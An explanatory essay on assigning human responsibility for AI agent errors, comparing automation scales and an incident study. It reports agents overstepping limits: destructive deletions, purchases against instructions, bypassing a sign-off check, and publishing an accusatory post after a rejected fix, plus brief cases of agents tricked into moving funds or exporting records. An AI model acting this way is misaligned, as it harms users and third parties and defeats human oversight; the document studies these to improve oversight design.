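# Defining the human's role in AI agent products by responsibility rather than capability

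## What does it mean to define a person's role by responsibility?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as sending messages, editing files or paying bills. Defining a person's role by responsibility means stating whether that person has to notice the agent's mistakes, is able to stop it, has to explain afterwards what happened, or bears the loss. This is useful because a capability label, which describes what the AI system can do and how reliably, leaves out what the buyer must do when it fails and goes out of date with each new model.

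### Agents and the people around them

Researchers and companies disagree about what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two leading developers' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition centers on a language model that directs its own processes and use of tools, the functions through which software reads or changes things outside itself. Both definitions describe what the machine does but leave out the person's role. In a study by Shome and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent cite, users were also unsure of their role, and some misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent.

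Four parties matter here. The provider is the company that builds the agent product or offers it to others. The deployer is an organisation that uses an agent in its own work or puts it in front of its customers. The user is the person who gives the agent its task. An affected third party is anyone else affected by the agent's actions. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers in much the same way. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) explains that a provider under the Act develops a system, or has others develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service, while a deployer uses it under its own authority. One person can hold two of these positions. For example, the owner of a small firm who runs an agent on the firm's books is both deployer and user.

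Listing the parties involved is not enough to assign responsibility. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., 2023), a white paper from OpenAI, imagines a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model's developer could have made the model more reliable, the company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the authority to spend, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each can blame the others, and the blame may fall on a party that had no reasonable way to prevent the purchase.

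### Four things that go by one name

Part of the trouble is that "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to separate four: a person can cause an event, have duties that come with a role, be legally liable for the event, or be morally responsible for it. For agent products, a slightly different division is more useful because it follows an error from the moment it occurs: the duty to detect it, the power to stop or undo it, accountability for it, and liability for it. Most of the cases below come from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 695 publicly documented incidents.

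The detection duty is the duty to notice an error that nobody has flagged. Lovable, a service whose agent writes apps, produced a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nothing caught the mistake before publication. More than 170 apps went out with it, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. The detection duty had fallen by default to whoever built and published the apps, since the people whose records leaked could not see the code. Quite possibly nobody had decided who should check. *What's my role?*, a 2024 paper on safety-critical AI, lists unassigned, duplicated and uncommunicated duties among the ways responsibility for a task can fail.

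Noticing an error is of little use without the power to stop or undo it. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent built on the OpenClaw software begin to delete her email in bulk. She saw the error at once and sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, more than 200 messages were permanently lost. The power to stop an action is also separate from the power to undo it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a product's design determines whether a person must approve an action, but whether the action can be reversed depends on the action itself. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and then could not restore their place.

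Accountability means having to explain and answer for an outcome to a client, regulator, employer or court. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 report to an Australian government department that contained fabricated academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, all produced by a chain of AI tools. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. The academic had no obligation to the department, but Deloitte, which had put its name to the report, had to answer for them.

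Liability means having to pay for a loss, or suffer a penalty for it, under the law. It often falls on whoever is accountable, but not always. Under vicarious liability, for example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong without having done anything wrong itself. When an agent causes a loss, it can be unclear who must bear it. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All these records may be accurate and still not settle the dispute. Google has a payment protocol that can carry proof of the user's limits between companies, but Luitel notes that it does not determine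 who bears the loss.

### What a capability label leaves out

Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes the invoice-processing feature as "autonomous" and as operating independently. It also states that the agent only creates drafts, and that users should always review a draft before approving it. Both descriptions are true, but a buyer who read only the first would expect to have very little to do and would not expect to spend time reviewing drafts.

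*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that developers decide how much autonomy an agent has, meaning how much it does without involving a person. Treating autonomy as a result of capability causes confusion, because a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the same idea to organisations, which should let an agent do only what they are prepared to be accountable for, even if it is able to do more. Saying that there is a "human in the loop" doesn't settle much either, because a regulator might have many different roles in mind for that human, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) stress in *Humans in the Loop*.

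Capability descriptions also become outdated. In 2023 Shavit and colleagues wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could so far complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. Three years later Wang and colleagues were cataloguing agents that ran code, operated other programs and spent their users' money. The description of GPT-4 no longer fits current agents, but the question of who should have stopped the plane ticket purchase still applies.

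Capability still matters, because a more reliable agent makes fewer errors and leaves its user fewer to find. But a lower error rate doesn't determine who must find the remaining errors or what that person can do about them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how much it completes between points of human involvement. All twelve of their failure types appeared in both the 453 low-autonomy incidents and the 242 high-autonomy incidents, but in different forms. With high autonomy, what would have been a wrong answer that the user could reject was instead a deletion or a payment that had already happened. Their study covers only incidents that reached the press or a public database, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

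### One invoice agent in three set-ups

Suppose a small building firm receives a few dozen supplier invoices a month. The owner signs up for an agent that reads the invoices in the firm's email, looks up each supplier, enters the bill in the accounts and instructs the bank to pay. The model and its tools stay the same throughout. A timber merchant sends the same bill twice, the second time under a new invoice number, and the agent mistakes the second copy for a new bill.

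In the first set-up, the agent drafts payments, and the owner must approve each one before any money moves. To catch the duplicate, the owner has to open the draft, remember or look up the earlier bill, and reject the payment. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, recommends this division of labour, in which the agent may prepare the validation of an invoice but the finance department is responsible for the booking and the payment. In a firm of this size, the finance department is probably the owner.

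In the second set-up, the agent makes payments without waiting for approval while the owner watches. A screen lists the payments as they go out, and the owner can press a button to halt the agent. The second payment to the timber merchant leaves the account unless the owner is looking at the screen, recognises the bill and presses the button in time. After that, the owner can only ask for the money back, and whether they get it depends on the merchant and the bank.

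In the third set-up, the provider sells invoice payment as a service with a guarantee. The owner supplies the list of suppliers and a spending limit. The provider agrees to catch errors such as the duplicate and to cover the loss if one gets through. The owner may still be the first to spot the double payment on a bank statement, but is not responsible for looking for it.

The agent makes the same mistake for the same reason in all three cases, and any test of its capability would give the same score. But the owner's job differs in each case, and so do the consequences when the owner has a busy afternoon.

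Existing products already come close to these arrangements, sometimes within a single package. Ramp, which sells bill-paying software, has an agent that drafts bills from incoming email. A customer can have the software turn some drafts into bills automatically, although these still go through the customer's approvers. The software can also pay eligible invoices by card with no manual step. It creates a virtual card for the exact amount, enters it on the supplier's payment page on the due date and matches the transaction afterwards. Changing the settings can therefore change what a person at the customer's firm has to do.

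Some companies offer guarantees, though the one reported in *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* (Accounting Today, 2026) is narrower than the one imagined above. Magnetic's AI tax-preparation service waives its fee for a return if an error changes the final tax by $10 or more, but the guarantee doesn't cover losses beyond the fee. The company said it set the threshold low so that accounting firms would report the mistakes they catch, which means the customer still does some of the checking. Only 3% of users claimed in the spring 2026 season, a figure that excludes errors nobody noticed or reported.

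### Duties that a person cannot perform

A serious difficulty with defining roles by responsibility is that anyone can write a duty into a contract or manual without asking whether the person who receives it can carry it out, whereas a test can expose a false claim about capability. One of Porter and colleagues' criteria for assigning a role is that the duty must be practically achievable, given the person's abilities and the support available. They consider it unrealistic, for example, to expect a driver to take over instantly from an automated vehicle. Agents can also leave too little time to intervene. In one of Wang and colleagues' incidents, a coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups on the same service, in roughly nine seconds. Someone responsible for supervising that agent could have been watching closely and still been unable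 to save the data.

People tend to be blamed and penalized for failing in a duty even when they could not have performed it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent. But prosecutors did not charge Uber, despite well-documented engineering failures, and she alone was held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a person who bears liability in this way because they were nearest to the machine. An article in JOLT Digest, from Harvard's Journal of Law & Technology, adds that the law cannot require a person to step in just when long inactivity has left them least able to react. *The Integrator Advantage* describes employees in a badly designed system as "formally responsible but practically powerless".

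The problem remains even when a person reviews each bill before payment. Baum and Laux argue that a person's position in the process is meaningful only if they have the capacity, the information and the authority it requires, and that someone who clicks "approve" on every item without judgment is not overseeing the process. The owner of the building firm has the authority to refuse the timber merchant's second bill, but may lack the information. If the approval screen does not show the earlier invoice beside the new one, the draft looks like any other bill for timber.

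## What do existing scales of automation say about who must catch errors?

Since the 1970s, engineers have been describing people who, like the owner of the building firm, share a job with a machine. They have produced several scales that rank these arrangements by how much the machine does. Most of the scales make clear who acts at each level, but it is often harder to tell who must notice an error that the machine does not flag. In the owner's case, that determines whether anyone stops the timber merchant's second bill.

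In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published a ten-level scale of automation in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, the person does the job. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it doesn't need approval, but it tells the person early enough for them to stop it. From level 7 up, the computer does the whole job. It must report afterwards at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, and decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone at level 10. The scale covers who chooses, who acts and what the person is told, but not who recognises that an action is wrong. A level 7 agent could truthfully report that it had paid a timber merchant's bill, and the firm's owner would still have to work out that the firm had already paid it.

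### Driving: the line between Level 2 and Level 3

The best-known scale, which covers driving automation, comes from SAE International, a professional body for engineers in the vehicle industries. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016, defines six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). The levels apply to features, such as a motorway assistant, rather than whole cars, because a driver can switch a feature on and off.

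J3016 divides up the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of controlling a vehicle in traffic. One part is steering and controlling speed. Another is "object and event detection and response", which means watching the road for anything that matters and reacting to it. The standard treats fallback separately. Fallback means taking over, or bringing the car to a safe stop, when the system fails or leaves its "operational design domain", the conditions its maker designed it for, such as slow traffic on a motorway.

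| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who provides the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system, one function each | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, on request |
| 4 (limited conditions) | System | System | System |
| 5 (no such limits) | System | System | System |

For missed errors, the important change is in the middle column, between Levels 2 and 3. In *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, Tellis presents a flow chart that six carmakers developed for assigning the levels. A designer first establishes whether the feature handles steering, speed or both, and then whether it needs the driver's supervision during normal operation. A feature that handles both is Level 2 if it needs supervision, and Level 3 if it doesn't but relies on the driver to take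 over when something goes wrong. Tellis calls this distinction a "bright line" between low and high automation.

In the carmakers' example, a traffic-jam feature is steering the car and controlling its speed when debris falls from a truck ahead, which is outside the feature's design conditions. In a Level 2 car, the driver, not the system, must recognise the debris, and the carmaker must avoid a design that encourages the driver to stop watching. In a Level 3 car, the system must detect that it is reaching its limits early enough to alert a driver who is looking elsewhere, and the driver must respond to the alert. A Level 4 car must reach a safe place by itself and may keep control if a handover would be dangerous. A driver who was reading a message when the debris fell has therefore failed in a duty at Level 2 but not at Level 3. The carmakers did not think they had solved the Level 3 handover.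 Tellis writes that an interface able to bring back a driver who is looking elsewhere "requires invention".

The Level 3 driver must still notice one thing unprompted. Tellis lists a duty to determine whether the vehicle itself has failed in a way that affects safety, and to take over if it has. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's reproduction of the standard's table of roles, describes the Level 3 user as "receptive" both to requests to intervene and to such failures. Being receptive demands less than monitoring, because a person can be receptive to a burst tyre without looking out for one.

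Specialists disagree, however, about how much Level 3 demands of the driver. Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, reads J3016 as making the Level 3 driver responsible for monitoring the vehicle and for taking over "even without any notice at all" (*A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, 2021). He adds that some companies use "Level 3" to mean a car that stops safely even if its driver notices nothing. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, is closer to Tellis's view. It says that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving, and that at Level 3 a person drives only "if prompted". Much of the disagreement disappears when watching the road is separated from watching the vehicle. The division of tasks supports Tellis on debris in the road, but Koopman is right that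 the person remains responsible for noticing a mechanical failure that triggers no alert.

Neither reading helps when a Level 3 system misses the debris and gives no alert. Nobody in the car has to be watching the road, so no human can be relied on to catch the error. Koopman observes that J3016 classifies by intent, not capability, and *Driving Automation Definitions* describes a level as a promise from the developer to the public. J3016 therefore specifies who should notice a hazard if the product works as designed, but not who is accountable when it doesn't.

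### Koopman's modes and the liability he attaches to them

Koopman argues that the SAE levels take the engineer's view of the car when most people need the driver's. He cites the popular label "Level 2+", which the standard does not define, as a sign that the public vocabulary no longer works. The levels also leave out safety work other than driving, such as making sure children have their seat belts on. He proposes keeping the levels for engineers and giving everyone else four modes, each with a statement of what the driver is liable for.

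In the *assistive* mode, a person drives with help from features such as cruise control and is liable as in any ordinary car. In the *supervised* mode, the vehicle drives, but the person must watch continuously and take over at once if something goes wrong. They are responsible for safety unless the vehicle does something dangerous that a reasonable driver could not have countered in time. In the *automated* mode, the person may ignore the road and is not liable for driving errors, but remains responsible for duties such as securing cargo and dealing with the aftermath of a crash. In the *autonomous* mode, there is no human driver who could be liable.

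The exception in the supervised mode is unusual among these scales because it limits the duty to notice errors to what a person can do. Koopman also restricts when anyone should use the mode. He thinks an untrained driver can reasonably supervise lane-keeping and speed control on a highway if an effective system checks that the driver is paying attention. Once the car makes turns at intersections, he considers supervision too much to ask of an ordinary driver. He does not specify how much warning a reasonable driver needs to handle an error, so a court or an insurer would still have to decide case by case.

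Koopman treats road testing as a separate category, in which a trained safety driver is at the wheel and the testing organisation is responsible for safety. Under that rule, Uber would have been responsible for safety in the test that killed Elaine Herzberg, but prosecutors charged only the safety driver.

### Noticing a problem and answering a question

Robotaxis have no driver on board but still rely on people, and companies and their critics disagree over whether staff who help the cars remotely are "assistants" or "drivers". In response to this dispute, *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* (Koopman, 2026) sets out six roles instead. An operator continuously controls at least part of the machine's motion. A supervisor monitors it and intervenes. A decider answers its requests for a decision or an approval. A responder handles incidents that the system cannot. Someone on standby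 waits to take up one of the other roles, and a maintainer keeps the equipment working. People in each role can be on site or remote.

The difference between the supervisor and the decider matters most for missed errors. A supervisor must intervene when needed, "even if the vehicle does not ask for help". A decider has no duty to watch, so the automation must detect the trouble and send a request, such as to confirm the colour of a traffic light or say whether a stopped vehicle is a school bus. If the request offers no specific choice and amounts to "what do I do now?", the person has become a responder.

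Robotaxi companies say that remote assistants are not responsible for safety, because the car's software remains in charge. A 2023 best-practice document from an industry consortium states that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions such as the dynamic driving task. Koopman replies that the software would not send a request if it were confident enough to act, so the remote assistant's answer changes what the car does and the assistant owes reasonable care. He also argues that a computer is not a legal person and owes no duty of care to other road users, and he calls the claim that it is "in charge" a form of "accountability laundering".

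The argument is convincing for the questions a decider receives, but it doesn't cover cases where the car should have sent a question and didn't. If the car classifies the school bus as a delivery van with high confidence, it sends no request. The decider has done nothing wrong, and there may be no supervisor. Koopman's answer is that the manufacturer and the operating company should settle liability between themselves, so that an injured person doesn't have to prove whether a human or a design flaw caused the harm. He leaves the detailed allocation for later work, but insists that it would be unjust to scapegoat a worker whose job made a mistake inevitable.

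He also denies that his roles correspond to SAE levels. A feature its maker advertises as Level 4 should perform the whole driving task alone, but in practice it may depend on remote deciders, responders and a pool of standby staff. A buyer or regulator who knew only the level would not know those jobs existed.

### Five roles for the user of an agent

The scales for AI agents borrow heavily from those for driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, puts the most weight on the user and names each level after the user's role. They argue that autonomy is a design choice, and support this by imagining an agent whose model, tools and request (a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States) stay the same while only the way it involves the user changes.

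An *operator* plans the work and calls on the agent for help with particular steps. A *collaborator* splits the work with the agent and can take over any part. A *consultant* leaves the planning and most of the work to the agent, which regularly asks for advice. The consultant can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take control directly. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something like a password or is about to take a consequential action. An *observer* can only read a log and press an emergency off-switch.

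The roles specify how a user can intervene more clearly than they specify what the user must notice. The collaborator may take over if the agent invents references, but someone has to notice first. In the approver's version of the research task, the agent chooses its own datasets and skips articles it cannot open. A badly chosen dataset would not block the work, so the agent would have no reason to contact the approver about it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang acknowledge the difficulty in their open questions, which include how an agent can reliably tell which actions need approval and how to stop approval from becoming a rubber stamp. If the building firm's owner required approval for every payment, the owner would at least see the timber merchant's second bill. If the owner required approval only for bills that the agent flagged as suspicious, the agent would pay this one without asking.

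Feng, McDonald and Zhang also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To help determine that level, a tester would run the agent on a set of tasks without a user. If the agent fell short of a chosen success rate, the tester would add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passed. An agent that passed alone would count as fully autonomous. If the required success rate were 95%, an agent could fail one task in twenty and still qualify for the observer level, and the certificate would not assign responsibility for those failures to anyone. The tester also knows the right answers, whereas an observer reading a log usually does not.

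### What an organisation allows

Feng, McDonald and Zhang leave the choice of level to the developer. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (July 2026), Haining Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil give it to the organisation that uses the agent, and score the agent on both capability and allowed autonomy. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system able to run an entire operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5, with the human's part labelled "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". Reviewers start at the highest level of autonomy that the agent's capability permits and step down until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the organisation should not deploy the system in its current form.

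Each allowed level comes with a note on accountability. At A1, the person who started the task corrects the error. At A2, the agent only advises, so its mistakes do harm when people act on its advice. At A3, it acts under supervision. At A4, nobody supervises the individual steps, and Zheng and colleagues attribute failures mostly to bad design or specification. At A5, the organisation that delegated the authority is accountable.

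A3 covers more than one kind of human work, because an agent qualifies if a person approves its actions, if the actions are reversible, or if other measures limit the damage from unapproved actions. The owner who checks each payment before it leaves and the owner who watches payments go out could both be "eyes on", provided the second had some way to limit the damage. Only the first is certain to see each bill before the money moves. At A4, people remain available for exceptions and escalation, but the framework does not assign anyone to find errors that the agent fails to escalate.

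Two ExxonMobil systems show the method in use. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. The reviewers scored it C4 but allowed only A3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It scored C3 and runs at A2, as an adviser, because a sizing mistake is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. The reasoning is that an engineer can still catch a flawed recommendation but might not catch a flawed action. The system is also held at A2 because nobody can check its outputs against an independent record of the truth, which makes the engineer's review harder too. Automated checks on the system's reasoning should help, but the paper does not report how many flawed recommendations the engineers or the checks caught.

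### Levels built for liability

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, starts from the question of liability. Its five levels are based on how wide a range of tasks the agent handles, whether the user or the system determines when and how it acts, and how freely it can reach outside tools and websites. A Level 1 agent does narrow tasks under close control, while a Level 5 agent pursues open-ended goals with very little human involvement. Interface takes the link between control and liability from the UK's law on automated vehicles and proposes that liability shift towards developers as the user's control shrinks.

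The brief is unclear about whether liability starts to move away from the user at Level 3 or Level 4. Its summary says liability rests largely with the user at Levels 1 and 2 and starts to shift at Levels 3 and 4. Its main text says users are "in charge" up to Level 3 and liability moves away from them at Levels 4 and 5.

Using control as the test also overlooks that a user may be able to stop an agent but have no sign that it needs stopping. Interface treats monitoring as one of the ways a user can influence an agent, and says courts should consider what a reasonable person would have done. But it leaves open how to define being "in charge" and what the agent's equivalent of a car's takeover alert should be. It also acknowledges that there is no good way yet to measure which level an agent is at.

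### What 695 incidents add

All these scales are proposals about how arrangements should work, whereas Wang and colleagues collected cases in which arrangements had failed. They searched the 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents, as of 17 June 2026, for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each against the news reports behind it and excluded 255 because no agent was involved, no actual failure had occurred, or the failure had not arisen between the agent and the people around it, which left 695 cases.

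Two of the researchers then developed categories from the incidents, starting with a random 200 and revising the definitions over more than sixteen rounds. They assigned each incident to one of two bands of autonomy. In the low band, a person was involved in each contribution the agent made. In the high band, the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or observed. To test the coding, both researchers independently coded 139 incidents. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.95 on autonomy and ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 on the failure types.

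One incident could show several of the twelve failure types, so the columns below add up to more than the 453 low-autonomy and 242 high-autonomy incidents.

| Failure type | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear origin of information | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 |
| Agent exceeds the task | 170 | 91 |
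| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 |
| Failed stop or handover | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 |
| Behaviour drifts over time | 43 | 13 |
| Authority extends too far | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 |

The row on undetected failures is the most relevant to the scales. In 114 of those incidents, a person was involved at every step, yet the error still affected later work or other people. Evidently, a person can look at each output and still miss what is wrong with it. In the row on timely intervention, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of the 60 cases were in the high band. In one, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone disguised the request as routine administration. The export required no approval, and the log entry appeared only after the data had gone.

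What a person can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on the set-up, as other incidents show. A user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop but could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. While clearing one project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent wiped an entire drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, leaving little to recover. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen, whereas he would have received a list if the set-up had allowed it only to report.

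The study also gives reasons not to rely on a level of automation or an approval step alone. Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and so bypassed the two-person sign-off normally required for live systems, even though that check still existed on paper. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. People can also supervise a system less closely after it has worked well for a long time. Before a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged, despite repeated warnings.

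The counts cannot show which set-up is safer, because incident databases leave out the many times the same agents worked. The 114 undetected failures at low autonomy may outnumber the 38 at high autonomy simply because more people used chatbots than agents that act alone. Press coverage favours severe cases and consumer products, and misses errors that staff caught quietly or that nobody has found yet. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records their search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study. At that rate the full set would contain roughly 230 more, although all 23 fitted the existing categories.

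The comparison between the bands also has weaknesses. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and those with high autonomy come mostly from the later years, so some differences may reflect newer products or changing press interest. The databases do not record autonomy, so the researchers inferred it from news reports. Their high band includes both users who approved a plan in advance and users who saw only a summary afterwards, though the first group had a chance to stop the error. Because the categories were based mostly on low-autonomy incidents, the finding that high autonomy needs no new category is partly a result of the method.

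The claim about set-ups is based on comparing different incidents, mostly involving different products. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest a more direct test, which would keep the model and task the same, change the set-up, and record whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure.

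## How can an AI agent product be classified by who must catch its errors?

A buyer who wants to know who must catch an agent's errors can piece together an answer from work on self-driving cars, office software and tort law (the law of compensation for harm). No standards body or single author has published such an answer as one scheme. The classification below combines several people's ideas, and none of them has endorsed the combination. It puts four questions to each kind of action that an agent takes:

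1. Who must notice an error that nobody has flagged?
2. Can they check before the action takes effect, or only once it is under way or finished?
3. Who can stop the action or undo it?
4. Who bears the loss if nobody notices?

The question about noticing comes from Koopman's distinction between a supervisor and a decider. The question about timing follows Data & Society (2026), a research institute that drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to distinguish auditing an agent's work afterwards from monitoring it as it happens and from steering it. The question about undoing reflects the distinction in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* between approving an action and being able to reverse it. The question about loss draws on *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026), which distinguishes the "interface boundary", where people start a task, from the "accountability boundary",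 where responsibility, evidence and sign-off sit. A company can let a new agent take over the interface without changing who is responsible.

The first question is who must notice an error, because the power to stop an action is little use to someone who has not noticed a problem. The question of who bears the loss comes last because we can then check whether that person could have caught the error.

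### The four classes

A quick way to tell the classes apart is to ask what happens if the user does nothing.

| Class | Who must notice an unflagged error | If the user does nothing | Who can stop or undo it | Who bears the loss, if it follows the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before effect | User | The action does not happen | User, by refusing | User |
| Supervision | User | The action goes ahead | User, if there is time or the action is reversible | User |
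| Decision on request | Agent, which must then ask | The agent goes ahead unless it has asked | User, once asked | Provider or deployer for a question never asked; user for a careless answer |
| Provider-answerable service | Provider | The service carries on | Provider | Provider |

Software cannot owe anyone a duty, so in decision on request the duty to notice errors belongs to whoever built or configured the agent. The last column shows who would bear the loss if it fell on whoever had the duty to notice, but contracts often assign it to someone else.

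Microsoft's Payables Agent is an example of review before effect, because it only creates drafts and a bill goes no further until someone approves it. *Agents Need Responsibility* (Kellogg, 2025) describes how GitHub's Copilot coding agent names both the agent that did the work and the person on whose behalf it did it. Kellogg treats that person as having verified the work. But the "on behalf of" label appears when the agent starts work, so it identifies who must answer for the result without showing that they checked it.

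To check an agent's work properly, a reviewer needs evidence other than the agent's own confidence. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical law firm where a paralegal must approve a contract assistant's suggestions. The paralegal can't trace the suggestions to legal rules or precedents, and so can judge only whether they sound plausible. The right amount of evidence depends on the reviewer. In interviews reported in *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), experienced clinicians wanted short signals to compare with their own judgment, while less experienced ones needed fuller reasoning to learn from.

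Under supervision, the action goes ahead unless the person intervenes. Lane-following in a car is the most familiar example. Among agents, ExxonMobil's system for repairing gaps in drilling data comes close, although a person also approves its more consequential repairs. According to *Separating Capability from Permission*, the company thought supervision was workable there because staff can check the results against an independent record, each component reasons in only three or four steps, and the repairs are reversible.

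A supervisor also needs to see what the agent is about to do. In one incident described by Wang and colleagues, an attacker reached the dashboard of a trading agent and tricked it into moving funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet. A person who only reads the log afterwards is still a supervisor in this classification, but a weak one, because they can help only if the action can be undone.

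In decision on request, the user may look away until the agent asks for a decision. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works partly this way. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) reports that it runs in a restricted environment and has approval policies for operations that need wider access. However, because these requests depend on permissions, the agent may make a mistake within its permissions without asking. Yao also describes an agent that should have asked but didn't. Sebastian Heyneman told it to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He said he could not pay that, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

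Even when the system does prompt a person, that person may be unable to respond well. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the alarm system at Notre-Dame Cathedral, which did not use AI. In April 2019 it detected a fire and sent the monitoring office a short message without the fire's exact location. The employee on duty was working alone on his third day in the job. He phoned a guard, who climbed to the wrong attic, and then a manager, who didn't pick up. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. The employee needed a specific location, some training and permission to call the brigade himself.

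The provider-answerable service is the hardest class to find in a pure form. Robotaxis are the nearest case. The passenger chooses a destination, and the company's staff respond to the car's requests for guidance and deal with incidents. Those employees may themselves be supervisors or deciders, because the class describes only the customer's position. Automated investment advice is a partial case. Hydari and Muzaffar note that in the United States such services operate under the rules for registered investment advisers, with official guidance on how firms should oversee their algorithms. The client still bears the ordinary risk that investments lose value.

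A customer of such a service needs to know what the provider covers and how to make a claim, but doesn't need tools for finding errors. The customer also needs a record of what the agent did, which the provider usually holds. Yao proposes that courts count missing or selective logs against the company that controlled them.

### One product can fall into several classes

The classification applies to individual actions, because a single product often treats different actions differently. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can require approval for editing files, running commands and making network requests. Yao describes how customers can also add "hooks", which intercept an action and allow it, block it or ask a person. If a firm requires approval for every network request but allows all file edits, the requests fall under review before effect and the edits fall, at best, under supervision.

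A single label for a whole agent can hide differences in how its actions are reviewed, as an incident from February 2026 shows. A software developer gave an agent broad freedom to find bugs, propose fixes to other people's projects and blog about its work. The volunteer who maintained one of those projects rejected a fix because AI had generated it. The agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. The volunteer, who had no part in deploying the agent, had reviewed the fix before it could take effect, and that review worked, but nobody read the blog post before it went out.

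One piece of office work can fall into more than one class. Hydari and Muzaffar separate scoring a supplier's risk from approving the supplier. Software can combine sanctions lists, financial data and delivery records into a score that staff can check against the inputs, and the software's vendor can guarantee the score's quality. Approving the supplier commits the company to a relationship, and named people or committees remain responsible for that decision. A vendor could therefore sell the score as a provider-answerable service while the customer keeps the approval under review before effect.

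How easily someone can reverse an action also affects which class suits it. *Separating Capability from Permission* treats an agent's changes to a code repository as reversible, since the repository keeps earlier versions, but not its commands to an industrial chemical process. Supervising the code changes after the fact may be reasonable, but for the chemical process that would be too late.

### Classifying the invoice agent

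The building firm's agent has mistaken a second copy of a timber merchant's bill for a new bill, and nothing has flagged the error. In the first set-up, called review before effect, the owner must notice it. The payment does not go out until the owner approves it, so the owner can still refuse, but the firm loses the money if the owner approves.

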